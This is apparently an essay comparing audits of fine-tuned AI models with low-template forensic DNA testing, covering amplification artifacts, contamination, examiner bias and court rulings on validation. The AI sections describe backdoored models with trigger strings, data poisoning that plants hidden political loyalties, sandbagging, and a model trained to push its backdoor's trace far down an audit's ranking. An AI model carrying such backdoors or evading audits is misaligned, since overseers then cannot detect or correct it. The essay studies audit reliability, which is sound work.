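$$z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}} = (z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{parent}}) + (z_{\text{parent}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the fine-tuning under investigation. The second is the difference between the true parent and the model the auditor used in its place, and LDA multiplies both by α. An auditor could use the wrong parent if a supplier misstates which version it started from, or if the publisher of the base model updates it without changing its name. The software gives no warning, because LDA runs on any two models that split text into the same tokens.

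Google DeepMind's comparisons of its own Gemini models suggest what the second bracket might contain. When its agent compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reported that one of them made every hero male in short stories about brave people and repeatedly named them Elias Thorne. In another pair, one model was more willing to comply with unsafe requests, and in a third, one model often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons. These are ordinary differences between one company's products. But if another company fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash and an auditor used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference, LDA would amplify the Elias Thorne pattern along with the effects of the fine-tuning, and the auditor might wrongly attribute the pattern to the company that did the fine-tuning.

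An auditor with several candidate parent models can reduce this risk by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the suspect model and each candidate on ordinary text. The true parent should normally have the lowest divergence.

### Judges and auditing agents

An auditor has to interpret the output, and fragments can support more than one interpretation. One of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built brings up whales whenever a prompt contains the string "«DEPLOY-7»". When they examined it with a modified version of the Activation Difference Lens, the token "whale" ranked second. The rest of the top ten included "houston", "washington", "exxon", "nation" and "shell". Petrowitsch and colleagues knew to look for whales, but an auditor who didn't could reasonably have suspected a bias towards the oil industry. Diff Mining ranked "whale" first on the same model, but its top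 ten also included "whisper", "whitney" and "whisk", apparently because they begin with the same letters.

Auditors often use another language model as a judge. Lamerton and Roger tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers that their five simpler techniques had produced. They warned it that models under pressure often make up secret loyalties, and told it to report one only if the politician, the condition and the behaviour all matched. It flagged 106 answers, but only 71 of these held up when read by hand. In a check on a different set of 50 conversations, Lamerton and Roger disagreed with the judge five times, each time because it had reported a loyalty that they could not see.

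The model that summarised the CDD texts was sometimes more sceptical, and in 6 of 20 summaries it concluded, without being asked, that the training documents were synthetic. In one case it had noticed the same author writing about baking, molecular biology and medieval studies. Even the top grade for these summaries allowed minor invented details. A high grade is therefore good evidence that CDD recovers what was in the training documents, but much weaker evidence that it invents nothing.

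Google DeepMind tested directly for invented findings by giving its diffing agent two identical models, so that any difference it reported had to be false. The team instructed the agent to assume the models were the same, to reject that assumption only at the 5% significance level, and to beware of confirmation bias and small samples. The team describes the false positive rate as low but doesn't say it was zero, and expects a separate agent for checking hypotheses would reduce it substantially. Even an agent that met the 5% standard exactly would report a false difference in 1 run in 20, and the team normally ran its agent 50 times on each pair of models.

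Human experts have done badly too. *Diff Mining* cites a 2025 exercise in which a team examined five models to find out which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on certain tests. Two were sandbagging and three were innocent decoys. The team classified only one of the five correctly, so it failed to clear at least two of the innocent models.

An auditor can search the suspect for a concept that the reference lacks by using dictionary-learning methods, which break a model's activations down into "features" that each ideally stand for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that these methods can wrongly mark a feature as unique to the fine-tuned model. The mathematics used to train them can create the error. Fine-tuning may also merely change how a model represents a concept it already had, and current methods can't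 distinguish this from a new concept. The review recommends treating such features as hypotheses that need further validation.

### Testing the suspect without amplification

A defender of amplification can reply that it only has to produce leads, which the auditor can check by testing the suspect without amplification. Goodfire similarly recommends validating its method's findings with other tools. The check works well against noise. The name that LDA produced 98% of the time drops back to 55%, and the nonsense token returns to 3 in a million. The auditor doesn't need to wait for a suspicious sentence to reappear, because the suspect's own probability for each of the sentence's tokens is already available.

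This check is much less useful against the other artifacts. A model that has learned about Dr. Rodriguez may well mention her at α = 0, and the original model gave Petri loyal-looking answers without any amplification. In such cases the test confirms that the behaviour is real but doesn't show why the model has it.

If the behaviour disappears without amplification, it may have been an artifact, or the auditor may not have supplied the trigger. The whale model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contained the trigger string and in none when it did not. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first using only ordinary text. An auditor who followed up with ordinary prompts would have seen no mention of whales and might have dismissed a correct finding as noise.

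A careful attacker can hide even that trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of the whale model, penalizing it whenever it gave whale-related words more than a one-in-a-million chance in answers to prompts without the trigger. The highest rank Diff Mining gave any of those words fell from 1st to 8,582nd.

An auditor can still fail to elicit a behavior when it has been given the trigger. Lamerton and Roger trained three additional loyal models on data that was only 3% to 12.5% poisoned examples. These models showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of test conversations that met both conditions. Petri, which was given both the politician and the activating condition, elicited the loyalty from one model in 3 of 20 conversations and never elicited it from the other two.

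## What went wrong when laboratories amplified tiny DNA samples?

Forensic laboratories encountered both kinds of error, false signals and missed ones, when they began making DNA profiles from only a few cells in the late 1990s. They used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA in a tube. Heat separates the two strands of each DNA molecule. As the tube cools, short pieces of synthetic DNA attach on either side of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme called polymerase builds a new partner for each strand. This turns one molecule into two, and the machine then repeats the cycle.

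The standard British test used 28 cycles and worked best with one nanogram of DNA, according to the UK government's *A Review of the Science of Low Template DNA Analysis* (2008). That is the amount in about 160 cells, or a tiny spot of blood. The Forensic Science Service, then the main police laboratory in England and Wales, used 34 cycles for fainter traces, such as skin cells left by a touch, and called the technique low copy number (LCN) testing. If the enzyme copied every molecule in every cycle, 28 cycles would turn one molecule into about 270 million, and 34 cycles would turn it into about 17 billion, which is $2^6$, or 64, times as many.

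The copied stretches are places, or loci, where a short DNA sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each version is called an allele. Someone who inherited 14 repeats from one parent and 16 from the other is recorded as "14,16" at that locus. An instrument sorts the copies by length and charts each allele as a peak. A DNA profile lists these pairs, at ten loci in the British test, plus a marker for sex.

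Far fewer people share all the pairs than share any one of them. *Forensic DNA Statistics* (Thompson, Mueller and Krane, 2012), an article for defence lawyers, gives an example with three loci. The pairs occur in about 1 in 18.5, 1 in 8.9 and 1 in 27.8 white Americans, so about 1 person in 4,600 has all three. With ten or more loci, the frequency can be as low as one in billions.

### What chance does to a few molecules

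A sample of 25 picograms (trillionths of a gram) contains the DNA of about four cells, and so about four copies of each allele. If a laboratory divides it among three tubes, the chance that a particular tube gets no copies of the 16 allele is $(2/3)^4$, or about 20%. The enzyme may also fail to copy a molecule that reaches the tube.

Analysts call this loss of an allele drop-out. It makes a true 14,16 look like a 14,14. Carol Mayne points out in *Hearsay*, an Australian legal journal, that the laboratory would then fail to exclude a suspect who really is a 14,14, even though the DNA came from someone else.

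Sometimes both alleles are detected, but one has been copied more than the other. Suppose a tube holds one molecule of each, and in the first cycle the enzyme copies allele 14 but misses allele 16. Even if every later cycle works perfectly, the peak for allele 14 ends up twice as high. In ordinary tests, the lower peak of a pair is usually at least 70% as high as the other. An analyst might therefore mistake this imbalance for a mixture in which two people contributed allele 14 and only one contributed allele 16.

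Stutter is a copying error in which the enzyme slips and makes a copy that is usually one repeat too short, so a true 16 also produces a small peak at 15. In ordinary tests with the kit that Mayne describes, the stutter peak stays below 14% of the height of the true one, and analysts can discount it. With very little DNA, the stutter peak can be much higher, and scientists have occasionally seen it exceed the true peak, so a suspect who has a 15 may seem to match.

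The fourth effect, drop-in, comes from stray fragments of DNA. A 12 that appears beside a true 14,16 suggests a second person. If the 16 also drops out of the same tube, the result is 12,14, which is the wrong genotype. Spurious peaks have appeared even in negative controls, the tubes to which analysts add no DNA.

These effects become common somewhere between 100 and 200 picograms, but the boundary is rough. The Forensic Institute's *Confusion in Court on LTDNA and LCN* (2012) compares it to a speed limit, because a driver under the limit can still be dangerous. The same weight of DNA may give reliable results in one sample and unreliable results in another that has degraded. The institute was not neutral, since its Professor Jamieson challenged LCN results in court, but mixtures illustrate its point. Thompson and his co-authors note that if one nanogram contains the DNA of two people in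 a ratio of 10 to 1, the minor contributor left less than 100 picograms. The part of the sample that incriminates someone may therefore be full of chance effects even though the total amount of DNA looks ample.

Ignoring drop-out can make a match look much stronger than it is. US guidelines from 2010 recommended two peak-height thresholds, a lower one to separate real peaks from noise and a higher one below which a peak's partner may be missing. Most Texas laboratories adopted the higher threshold only between 2010 and 2015. Many of them used a statistical method that is invalid at any locus where an allele may have dropped out, so they then had to leave such loci out of the calculation. In one case the reported figure went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 38, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Audit Report for Austin Police Department Forensic Services Division DNA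 Section* (2016).

### Reporting only what repeats

Laboratories guarded against chance by dividing a sample into two or three parts, amplifying each separately, and reporting only the alleles that appeared at least twice. Grisedale and van Daal (2012), in *Comparison of STR profiling from low template DNA extracts*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this consensus rule. They took blood from five people whose profiles they knew, diluted the DNA to 100 or 25 picograms, and made 15 final profiles under each condition. Their newer kit used 30 cycles as standard and covered 16 loci.

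| DNA and method | Two-allele loci that lost one allele | Loci that vanished | False alleles in 15 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pg, 30 cycles | 3% | 0% | 2 |
| 100 pg, 34 cycles | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| 100 pg, 34 cycles, split in three, consensus | 9% | 0% | 0 |
| 25 pg, 30 cycles | 44% | 21% | 0 |
| 25 pg, 34 cycles | 33% | 5% | 6 |
| 25 pg, 34 cycles, split in three, consensus | 50% | 33% | 0 |

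At 100 picograms, the extra cycles recovered six lost alleles and added 30 false ones. At 25 picograms, they were worthwhile because they recovered far more alleles than they falsely added. The consensus rule removed every false allele at both amounts, but at 25 picograms it also cut the share of complete and correct loci from 67% to 29%. Grisedale and van Daal concluded that a laboratory with so little DNA would learn more by amplifying it all at once and using statistics that allow for chance effects.

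They also warned that the rule is less reliable than its perfect score suggests. Random fragments rarely turn up twice, but stutter can, because it always falls in the same places. Their software had filtered out 114 stutter peaks before they counted the false alleles. They used clean blood from one person at a time, whereas crime samples are often degraded or mixed.

### The Phantom of Heilbronn

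Repeating the test does not protect against DNA that contaminated the sample from the start. For years, police in Germany, Austria and France searched for a woman whose DNA had turned up at some 40 crime scenes, including that of the 2007 murder of a police officer in Heilbronn. Thompson (2012) reports in *Forensic DNA Evidence* that it was found on guns, cigarette packs and even biscuits. The police offered a reward of 300,000 euros. In 2009 they discovered that the DNA came from their own cotton swabs, which had been contaminated by a woman who worked in the factory that made them.

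The tests had worked properly, and repeating them on the same swabs would have found her DNA every time. A control would have exposed the error only if it had included an unused swab from the same batch, rather than just an empty tube. A year earlier, the UK government review had found that two of Britain's three main DNA providers did not check batches of such supplies for DNA.

Contamination also happens inside laboratories. In Washington State, a laboratory that reopened an old rape case matched the evidence to a juvenile offender who would have been a toddler at the time of the crime. The laboratory had used his sample for training, and some of his DNA had got into the evidence. His age exposed the mistake, but a suspect old enough to have committed the crime might have had trouble persuading anyone that the match was wrong. Thompson adds that the first test sometimes uses up the sample,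 leaving nothing to retest.

### Reading the evidence with a suspect in mind

Even when the DNA is genuine, an analyst has to decide which peaks to treat as real. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, tested how much those decisions vary. They used DNA results from a gang rape in Georgia, in which one attacker had named other men in return for a lighter sentence. State law required corroboration of his testimony. The original analysts, who knew about the case, provided it by concluding that they could not exclude one of the named men, Kerry Robinson, from the mixture.

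Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts to 17 analysts at another laboratory, along with the technical details but nothing about the crime. Twelve excluded him, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts. All 17 worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, so their disagreement is good evidence that reading a mixture involves personal judgement. The results are weaker evidence that knowing about the crime swayed the original analysts, because nobody gave that information to a comparable group, and the two laboratories may have had different habits. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from real casework.

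Hampikian's laboratory also compared the mixture with four other people. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, all four shared at least as many alleles with it as Robinson did, and the closest match was a 22-year-old woman. A judge vacated Robinson's conviction in January 2020 after a new DNA analysis. He had served almost 18 years (News4Jax, *DNA analysis clears Georgia man who served 17 years*, 2020).

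William Thompson's objection is more general. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile can adjust the criteria for a match until the suspect meets them. In a 2009 paper, Thompson named this problem after the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. In a sexual assault case that Thompson and colleagues describe, the defendant had alleles 8 and 14 at one locus, but the evidence showed only an 8. The laboratory said that the 14 had dropped out, mainly because the defendant had a 14. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that the defendant was the source, when the true source could have had two copies of allele 8.

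Each such allowance widens the group of people who would have matched. Suppose 10% of the population's alleles at this locus are 8s. Then 1% of people are 8,8, but 19% have at least one 8, and all of them match if the analyst allows for drop-out. If the analyst would also have explained away the 8 as drop-in, everyone would match at this locus. Thompson and colleagues compare the calculation to estimating the length of a rubber band, because no one knows how far the analyst would have stretched the criteria for a different suspect.

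Analysts who use software still have to choose which amplifications to include. In a Belfast trial, a laboratory had amplified DNA from a mobile phone three times, with slightly different results. A program called TrueAllele calculated how many times more probable the results were if the defendant had contributed DNA than if a random person had. The answer was 24,000 using all three amplifications and six billion using only one, and the company behind the program reported the second figure. Its president said he had picked the most informative amplification, while defence experts, including two of the article's authors, said he had picked the most incriminating one.

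Analysts can prevent much of this by interpreting the crime sample before they see any suspect's profile, as Krane, Ford and colleagues propose in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008). The TrueAllele company did this in another case when a defence lawyer asked. If it had done so in Belfast, there would have been much less to dispute.

### Samples that nobody tested

Laboratories can also be too cautious about small samples. In 2018, Queensland's state laboratory stopped routinely processing samples from serious crimes if they contained between 0.001 and 0.0088 nanograms of DNA per microlitre, and told police that there was too little DNA to continue. A commission of inquiry under Walter Sofronoff, a former judge, found in 2022 that this statement was untrue. The laboratory could have concentrated and amplified the samples, and some would have yielded usable profiles. Detectives who read the statement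 had no obvious reason to ask for more work.

The upper cut-off corresponds to about 130 picograms in a reaction that takes 15 microlitres. Grisedale and van Daal got nearly complete profiles from 100 picograms with the standard number of cycles. They used fresh blood, and many crime samples would have done worse. Low-template work often fails, and one British police force put its rate of full profiles at about 6%. That low rate is a reason to tell investigators the odds instead of reporting that nothing can be done.

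Amplification can also fail without anyone noticing. The Forensic Science Service realised in 2003 that substances in some samples were blocking the reaction, and it had to retest about 5,000 of them.

### How far the comparison with AI audits holds

Most of these errors have a counterpart in AI audits. A backdoor that leaves no trace in the amplified text resembles drop-out. Dr. Elena Rodriguez, the invented expert whom CDD kept recovering, resembles the swab worker, because her name was in the training documents before anyone began to look for hidden behaviour. A politician's name that a model happens to favour after innocent fine-tuning only superficially resembles drop-in, because it recurs in every batch of text, whereas drop-in varies from tube to tube. An auditor who reports only what repeats will therefore keep the name, much as the consensus rule can keep stutter.

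The empty tube also has a counterpart in Google DeepMind's trial of its agent on two identical models. This check cannot test LDA, because identical models have identical logits, so α multiplies a difference of zero. To learn what LDA does to innocent training, an auditor needs a clean fine-tuned model, preferably a matched control like those Petrowitsch and colleagues trained.

PCR is meant to multiply every target molecule by the same factor, and imbalance is a failure, whereas LDA multiplies token probabilities by different factors on purpose. Peak heights in a DNA profile therefore give at least a rough idea of how much DNA each person left, but the frequency of a phrase in amplified text is a poor guide to its frequency in normal use.

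A DNA kit also comes with a recommended number of cycles, so a court can see when a laboratory has departed from it, but LDA has no standard α. An auditor who raises α until the suspected loyalty appears is stretching Thompson's rubber band. Auditors could apply the equivalent of sequential unmasking by fixing α, the prompts and the criteria for a finding before generating any text, and by having someone who does not know the accusation interpret the output.

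AI auditors have a great advantage over DNA laboratories because testing does not use up a model's weights. They never have to divide a limited sample to repeat a test, and the accused company's expert can run the same test on an identical file. But unlimited retesting also gives an auditor more results to choose from. The Belfast dispute was about one amplification out of three, while an AI auditor could run 3,000 and show a court only the most incriminating result.

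A burglar can wear gloves or leave someone else's cigarette end, but can't influence how polymerase copies the DNA left at the scene. A person who tampers with a model can train it to defeat a particular audit, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did when they pushed whale-related words far down Diff Mining's ranking. A laboratory can measure drop-out on known samples and expect similar rates in similar casework. But an auditor who measures how often a method misses ordinary backdoors learns little about how often it would miss one made by an attacker who has read the paper describing the method.

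AI audits have no equivalent of population genetics, and this is the hardest gap to fill. DNA analysts can calculate the odds of a coincidental match because scientists have measured how common each allele is. They can multiply these frequencies because people inherit the alleles at different loci almost independently. There appear to be no comparable figures for how often honestly fine-tuned models praise one politician at a given α. Auditors could not multiply such figures anyway, because 50 amplified texts that name the same doctor all come from the same weights, so they are not independent. Auditors could start collecting figures by amplifying many models that they have good reason to think are clean. They would have to keep collecting them, because developers change their training methods every few months, whereas human allele frequencies barely change in a generation.

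## How did courts and reviewers judge low-template DNA?

Low copy number (LCN) testing met little challenge in British courts for its first eight years in casework. That changed in 2007 with the trial of Sean Hoey, who faced 58 charges over bomb and mortar attacks in Northern Ireland, including the 1998 Omagh car bomb, which killed 29 people. The prosecution argued that one man had built the timers for most of the devices. It relied on similarities between the timers, some fibres, and LCN results that appeared to show Hoey's DNA on parts of four devices, none of them the Omagh bomb.

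The judge, Weir (2007), sat without a jury in *The Queen v Sean Hoey* and rejected the DNA evidence mainly because of how people had handled the exhibits. He held that the prosecution had to account for each item from its seizure until a scientist sampled it. The police had collected these items in 1998 and 1999 without thinking about DNA. Someone had stuck tape on one timer after the army made it safe, and no witness could explain who or why. One officer described a police store as "a complete mess". The director of Northern Ireland's forensic laboratory remembered being shown a piece of a timer's box and wrote in an email, "I don't remember touching anything but who knows." Two police witnesses testified that they had worn protective clothing at a scene, but photographs proved they had not.

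Because of these failures, Weir would have disregarded the DNA even if the laboratory technique had been perfectly reliable, but he was worried enough about the technique to discuss it anyway. The defence experts, Dan Krane and Allan Jamieson, argued that scientists outside the Forensic Science Service had never validated LCN testing. They relied on American guidelines, which define validation as gathering the information needed to assess whether a procedure gives reliable results, under what conditions, and within what limits. The prosecution's main expert pointed to two journal papers that he and Peter Gill, the technique's inventor, had written.

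The laboratory normally tested a sample twice and reported the results that appeared in both tests. In one experiment for this case, it ran a third test, and the differing results removed the agreement between the first two. Weir was not satisfied that two papers by the technique's developers could validate it for use as evidence.

Roberts (2016) explains in *LTDNA Evidence on Trial* that the judge's remarks on validation did not bind other judges because they were not needed for the verdict. They still had a large effect. Prosecutors and police suspended the use of LCN evidence almost immediately, according to the lawyers Fenhalls and Costello, and reinstated it on 14 January 2008, less than four weeks after the verdict. In Northern Ireland, four prosecutions that depended heavily on it collapsed, according to 4NI's *Confusion as Report Clears DNA Evidence*.

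### Fit for purpose, with 21 recommendations

The Forensic Science Regulator, a new official responsible for standards, had asked three scientists led by Brian Caddy to review the technique. In their April 2008 report for the UK government, they called it "fit for purpose" and made 21 recommendations.

The favourable verdict rested largely on work by the Forensic Science Service's competitors. Orchid Cellmark and LGC Forensics had each found a way to get profiles from tiny samples with the standard 28 cycles, by cleaning up the copied DNA before measuring it. Both had also tested the 34-cycle technique and got it to work. The reviewers treated this as independent confirmation, and it was better evidence than two papers by the inventors.

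The Forensic Science Service took longer to provide its records. At first it supplied mainly published papers. The reviewers then explained that, to validate its method, a laboratory should take DNA from people with known profiles, dilute it to amounts between 10 and 200 picograms, test each amount many times, and compare the results with those profiles, then do the same with mixtures. The Service eventually sent comparable data, some of it from an unpublished in-house study. The reviewers found the delay hard to understand, since an accredited laboratory should keep such records ready for inspection.

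Most of the recommendations concern what people do before and after the DNA is copied. The reviewers wanted laboratories to measure the DNA in every sample, which the Service did not routinely do, and police to use DNA-free collection kits. They called for a national agreement on how to interpret drop-in, drop-out and mixtures, because no legal or scientific consensus existed. They wanted anyone introducing a new method to give the regulator the raw validation data first. They also wanted juries to hear that nobody knew what kind of cells the DNA came from or when it reached the object, and that it was more likely than in ordinary cases to have arrived through another person or surface.

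A copying process can work even if people disagree about how to read its output, so the two halves of the report are consistent. But a jury hears only the interpretation. Jason Gilder and colleagues, including Krane, replied in 2009 that the review had not established the technique's validity. The report partly supports this objection. The decisive data were unpublished, so outsiders could not check them, and the Service had been using the technique in casework since 1999. The reviewers also disclosed that Gill had joined the University of Strathclyde, where two of the three worked, ten days before they delivered the report. This doesn't show bias, but it was unhelpful in a review meant to restore confidence. The review is good evidence that LCN testing can recover correct alleles from known samples, but much weaker evidence about how often analysts reached the right conclusion from a dirty,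 mixed sample.

Part of the dispute was about what "validated" means. In the United States, federal judges and many state judges apply the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. They consider whether scientists have tested a method, whether it has a known error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. In *Validation issues around DNA typing of low level DNA* (2009), the forensic scientist John Buckleton found a significant gap between this standard and what a laboratory study can deliver, and a much smaller gap between laboratory studies and British guidance. He attributed much of the difference to judges and scientists using words differently. That may explain the disagreement over "validation", but agreeing on terms would not have supplied an error rate for LCN casework.

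### A line at 100 to 200 picograms

The Court of Appeal for England and Wales tried to settle the matter in 2009 in *R v Reed and Reed*, heard together with *R v Garmson*. The DNA in *Reed* came from fragments of plastic knife handles found after a killing, and in *Garmson* from a rape victim. Experts had told the court that chance effects became a serious problem below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 picograms of DNA. The court ruled that above 200 picograms, defendants could no longer challenge the validity of low copy number (LCN) testing without new scientific evidence. Between 100 and 200 picograms, experts would have to explain whether they could interpret the particular profile reliably.

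Roberts sees a practical reason for the rule. Without it, each trial judge might have set a different threshold depending on which experts testified. But he doubts that courts can lay down scientific facts, and the court allowed for the science to change. Defendants could still dispute how a sample was stored or how an analyst read it, as Dyas advised fellow lawyers in *Law in miniature*.

The court was also impatient with defence experts who had little experience of DNA laboratories, including one who had testified in *Hoey*. Roberts finds this objection unconvincing. A scientist can be very good at producing profiles but have a poor grasp of the statistics needed to interpret them, so hands-on experience is a doubtful test of which experts a court should hear.

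Within months of *Reed*, the Court of Appeal ruled that the threshold did not bar evidence from smaller samples. In *R v Broughton* (2010), police had found less than 100 picograms of DNA on match stalks from a firebomb planted at an Oxford college. The laboratory tested the DNA several times and combined the results into a profile that matched Mel Broughton, an animal rights activist. It put the probability that an unrelated person would match at less than 1 in a billion. Broughton's lawyers argued that *Reed* had made such small samples inadmissible. The court disagreed, because *Reed* had restricted challenges to evidence above the threshold but had not banned evidence below it. Repeated tests could deal with many chance effects, and in this case the alleles that recurred all matched Broughton's. Later that year, in *R v C*, the court said that a profile's reliability mattered, not the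 quantity of DNA.

Broughton nevertheless won his appeal. A defence expert had testified that the sample might contain a second person's DNA, which would have made the 1-in-a-billion figure invalid. The trial judge told the jurors that if they accepted this, they could still weigh the match for themselves, with caution. The Court of Appeal held that the jurors had no means of doing so, and that the judge should have told them to disregard the DNA evidence in that case.

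The Court of Appeal later loosened this position in *R v Dlugosz* (2013). Several mixtures contained 19 or 20 of the defendant's alleles, but the experts could not calculate a match probability for them. The court held that experts could sometimes still give an opinion on such a match if they made clear how limited the basis for that opinion was. This is hard to reconcile with the concern in *Broughton*, because a juror who hears that a match is impressive still doesn't know how many other people would match.

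### Misreading *Reed* in New Zealand

New Zealand's Court of Appeal considered LCN results from a metal bar in *R v Wallace* (2010). It looked for the weight of the DNA to compare it with the English threshold, but found no figure in the record. It concluded that *Reed* was of limited value.

The Forensic Institute, whose Professor Jamieson testified for the defence, argues that the court confused the problem, chance effects, with a rough guide to it, the weight of DNA. The English judges cared about weight because low weights tend to produce chance effects. In *Wallace*, according to Jamieson, the results themselves showed extensive drop-out, so nobody needed a weight to know that the problem was present. This logic is sound, because drop-out is more direct evidence of chance effects than weight is.

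The legal blog post *Small, but perfectly formed* (2010) quotes, with some irony, another passage of the judgment. The New Zealand judges reasoned that uncertainty about how the DNA reached an object does not diminish the fact that the profile matches. This is true, but it deals only with transfer. Drop-in and drop-out can make the profile itself wrong, in which case the match is not an established fact.

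### The split in American courts

New York's courts traditionally admit scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accept the method, a test from *Frye v United States* (1923). A judge who is unsure can hold a "*Frye* hearing" and listen to experts on both sides. New York City's medical examiner used 31 amplification cycles for its LCN tests, up from 28 for ordinary ones, and tested each sample three times.

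In *People v Megnath* (2010), a judge in Queens held such a hearing and decided that LCN testing was generally accepted, reasoning that it was basically ordinary DNA testing with extra cycles. About ten trial judges relied on his decision. By late 2014, a Brooklyn judge had held another long hearing, in *People v Collins*, and decided that neither LCN testing nor the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program the medical examiner had written to interpret the results, was generally accepted.

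The state's highest court considered this history in 2020. Cadman Williams had shot a man in the Bronx, and ordinary testing could not link him to the gun. LCN testing and the FST then produced a result said to be millions of times more likely if his DNA was in the mixture. The trial judge refused to hold a hearing, citing the decisions that followed *Megnath*. Fahey (2020) wrote for the court in *People v Williams* that this was a mistake. The ten later decisions added nothing to *Megnath*, which had relied on the medical examiner's support for its own procedure and on use of the technique abroad. The defence had submitted ten critical articles, including *Low Copy Number Typing Has Yet to Achieve "General Acceptance"* by Bruce Budowle, a leading American DNA scientist. Other American laboratories didn't use the technique for criminal casework.

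Fahey criticized the FST more harshly because the office that had developed it was also its only user and had not shared the software with outsiders. He called this "an invitation to bias". In a companion case, *People v Foster-Bey*, the court likewise held that deferring to an earlier ruling on the FST could not replace a hearing. A New Jersey court later ordered access to another program's source code in *State v Pickett*.

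The court in *Williams* held that the trial judge should have heard the experts, not that LCN testing was unreliable. It upheld the conviction because an eyewitness, video footage and a former girlfriend's testimony also implicated Williams.

Federal judges also disagreed. In *US v McCluskey* (2013), a judge in New Mexico excluded low-template results because the government had not shown them to be reliable. In *US v Morgan* (2014), a judge in Manhattan admitted LCN results from the New York City laboratory, which had done extensive validation. These decisions conflict less than they seem to because they concerned different laboratories with different supporting evidence.

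### Software that allows for drop-out

Meanwhile, laboratories began to interpret profiles with software such as TrueAllele, the program in the Belfast dispute. Previously, analysts had decided whether each peak was real and then declared a match. The software instead calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are with and without the defendant's DNA.

The calculation can handle the problem that earlier made analysts' reasoning circular. Take again the defendant with alleles 8 and 14 and the sample that showed only an 8, with 8s making up 10% of the population's alleles at this locus. Let $d$ be the chance that any one allele drops out, and ignore drop-in. If the defendant is the source, his 14 dropped out and his 8 did not, which has probability $d(1-d)$. If a random person is the source, that person either has two 8s, at least one of which survived, or has one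 8 and lost the other allele. The likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\text{LR} = \frac{d(1-d)}{0.01\,(1-d^2) + 0.18\,d(1-d)}$$

With a drop-out rate of 30%, the ratio is about 4.5, so the peak modestly supports the prosecution. With a rate of 1%, the ratio is about 0.84, and the same peak slightly favours the defence, because the 14 was unlikely to drop out. The analyst can no longer explain away the missing allele without accounting for how probable drop-out was. But the ratio depends on the drop-out rate, which the laboratory has to estimate from tests on similar samples.

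Real programs combine many loci and several contributors. The two leading ones, STRmix and TrueAllele, also use peak heights, including those of small peaks that analysts used to set aside. New York's highest court accepted this use of small peaks in *People v Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022). It upheld a trial judge's finding, made after a *Frye* hearing, that scientists generally accepted TrueAllele's approach. By March 2025, STRmix's makers counted 91 American laboratories using the program and more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide in which it had been used, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026).

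Scientific reviewers were more cautious about when the software could be relied on. In 2016, President Obama's science advisers concluded that published studies supported such programs for mixtures of up to three people, if the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and the total amount was sufficient. They wanted more studies outside those limits, preferably by people who had not developed the software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, went further in a 2021 draft review, finding too little public data for an outsider to assess how reliably DNA mixtures were interpreted. Many laboratories had tested their software but had often published only summaries.

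In *US v Gissantaner*, a Michigan laboratory had used STRmix on a three-person mixture from a gun and reported a likelihood ratio of 49 million. Daniel Gissantaner's supposed share of the DNA was 7%, well below the advisers' limit. A trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2021, noting that scientists had tested the software, published peer-reviewed studies of it and widely accepted it. Those are good reasons to trust STRmix in general, but weaker reasons to trust it with a 7% contributor.

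### Inside or outside the validated range

Before a laboratory uses such software in casework, it has to run its own validation study. Jin and colleagues explain that one goal is to establish the operational range, the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance. The number of contributors, their proportions of the DNA and the total amount of DNA all matter. For example, success with two-person mixtures at 200 picograms does not establish that the laboratory can perform acceptably on four-person mixtures at 50 picograms.

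A method's validated range is not always easy to find. After *Williams*, a Brooklyn court held a *Frye* hearing in *People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023), a case about a 1980 murder. The medical examiner had tested 19 picograms of DNA from under the victim's fingernail and reported a likelihood ratio of 476 million against James Burrus. The defence said the sample was below the validated limit of both the LCN technique and the FST. The laboratory's witness, Craig O'Connor, replied that its LCN validation had covered more than 800 samples and gone down to 6.25 picograms.

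The fingernail sample was a mixture, however, and O'Connor acknowledged that the laboratory had extrapolated its lower limits for mixtures. The sample's nineteen picograms of DNA, about as much as three cells contain, came from at least two people. O'Connor said that scientists routinely extrapolate. They do, but chance effects grow quickly when samples are this small, so results from larger samples are a poor basis for extrapolation. In 2014 a state scientific committee had declared that LCN testing required no minimum amount of DNA. The laboratory itself used a limit of five picograms, less than the DNA in a single cell.

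Some federal judges have made the operational range decisive. Jin and colleagues report that the courts in *US v Ortiz* and *US v Johnston* excluded software results because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratories' own validation studies. In *US v Lewis*, the court admitted some of the evidence and excluded the rest after a similar inquiry. This approach depends on laboratories setting honest limits, but Jin and colleagues found that a laboratory can comply with a leading American validation standard without setting any. Krane, one of their co-authors, has criticized these methods since *Hoey*.

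An amplified audit of an AI model would be open to the same challenge. Goodfire's experiments are good evidence that LDA can expose a planted phrase in a small chat model whose backdoor leaks. A supplier accused of hiding a political loyalty in a model a hundred times larger could accept that evidence and still ask what tests anyone had run on models like its own.

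## What must a validation study show?

A forensic laboratory would answer the supplier's question with two sets of records. In developmental validation, the developer of a DNA method tests it on known samples to learn what it detects, what can mislead it and how little DNA it can handle. Each laboratory that adopts the method then does an internal validation to show that its staff, instruments and rules of interpretation give acceptable results on the kinds of sample it receives. It can't rely on the developer's results alone, because a sound method can still fail if supplies are contaminated or analysts are poorly trained.

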